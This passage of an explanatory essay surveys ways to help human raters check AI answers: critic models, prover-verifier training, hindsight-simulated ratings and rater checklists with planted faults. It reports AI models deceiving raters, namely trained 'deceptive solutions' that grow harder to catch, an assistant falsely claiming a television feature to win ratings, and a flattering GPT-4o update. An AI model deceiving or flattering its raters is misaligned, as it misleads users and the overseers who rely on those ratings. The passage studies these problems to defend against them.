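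Critics could in principle check sources for the rater. If a critic opened the World Health Organization page and reported that it never mentions nitrate, the rater would have only that one sentence to confirm. Neither of these experiments tested this, because the evidence was the passage or the program itself. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaw, which would leave a rater with nothing to confirm. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

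### Answers written to be easy to check

A developer can train the model to write answers that a weaker reader can verify, instead of adding a critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first found that after they trained a model only to get the right answers, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking its solutions.

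Their alternative trains a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier. The prover has to get the verifier to accept its solutions, which must be honest and correct in some rounds and wrong in others. The verifier then learns from the wrong solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the honest solutions became easier to follow. People under time pressure also became better at checking the honest solutions, although nobody had trained the model on human verdicts.

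With this training, the model gained only about half as much accuracy as when the researchers trained it for correctness alone. They suggest that a developer could use one model to find the answer and another to explain it clearly. The deceptive solutions also became harder for people to catch as training went on. The method therefore produces a skilled deceiver as well as a clear explainer, and the developer must be sure which one is answering.

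When this kind of training works, judges don't need to ask where a claim comes from, because they can confirm each step from the text itself. They can check the plain well-water answer this way if it mentions that boiling salt water leaves the salt behind. Clear writing can't let them confirm the nitrate level in a particular well, because for that they have to trust somebody's measurement.

### Verdicts after the consequences

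A rater who can't tell whether advice is good when reading it may be able to tell later. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2025) that ordinary RLHF collects ratings too early, because people rate an answer by how well they expect things to turn out, and the answer shapes that expectation. For example, a shopping assistant can get a high rating by telling a customer that a television has a feature it lacks, but the same customer would give a low rating after discovering that the feature is missing.

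Waiting for real outcomes would slow training, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. An AI model predicts what would happen after the advice, and the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the prediction. They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, with AI models standing in for the evaluators during training. In a study with human users, an assistant trained this way helped people reach their goals more than one trained on immediate ratings did, and users were more satisfied with it.

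This remedy doesn't depend on provenance, since a customer looking at the television doesn't need to know where the assistant got its information. It also addresses the problem of giving too much weight to short-term feedback, which OpenAI identified as the fault when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o.

Simulating outcomes works best when a model misrepresents what it knows. Liang and colleagues show that outcomes drawn from the model's own picture of the world can still help, because they separate the rating from the expectations that the answer created. But if that picture is wrong, the simulated outcome will be wrong too. A model that has learned from kettle companies the false claim that boiling removes nitrate would simulate a family drinking safe water, and the rater would approve. Waiting for a real outcome would avoid this error but expose the baby to nitrate. A developer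 could instead have the boiled water tested in a laboratory, which would check the claim rather than collect preferences.

People never see some of the consequences of the advice they get. Someone who follows a mediocre investment plan for ten years may be content with it because they never saw how a better plan would have done.

### Checklists and separate questions

The easiest change is to the rating form. Librarians have long taught the CRAAP test, a list of questions about a source's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Brodsky and colleagues contrast it with lateral reading because it encourages close reading of the page itself. A rater who answered the questions from the screen would rate the polished well-water answer highly on most of them, because it cites a respected authority and a recent-looking page and appears meant to help. The rater would still need help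 judging its accuracy.

A list of actions may work better than a list of qualities. The Digital Polarization Initiative also gave students a short list, but its items were to search for other coverage, find the original and investigate the source. A model can learn to write text that appears current and authoritative, but it has much less control over what a rater finds elsewhere on the web.

Asking raters separate questions can also keep a good layout from hiding a bad citation. GopherCite's raters judged support separately from plausibility, and Coyne similarly recommends splitting a rating into dimensions. If the well-water rater had to answer "Does the cited page back this claim?" before choosing a favourite, the developer would at least have a record of whether anyone had looked. Raters could still guess, and answering honestly would mean opening two pages for every polished draft.

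Explicit criteria are easier to apply when someone already knows what is wrong. In McAleese and colleagues' experiments, people rating critiques agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug. Ordinary drafts don't come with such descriptions, but a developer can plant faults and describe them. For example, it could take a sound answer, replace a citation with a link to a real page on a related subject, and count how many raters notice. Hou and colleagues did something similar with AI judges by swapping the web addresses between references.

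Planted faults would also give raters some of the feedback that helped Jones and colleagues' participants, and might help them stay attentive. UK AISI points out that people who audit AI output may find that almost all of it is fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. Raters who know that one citation in twenty is planted have a reason to keep opening the citations.
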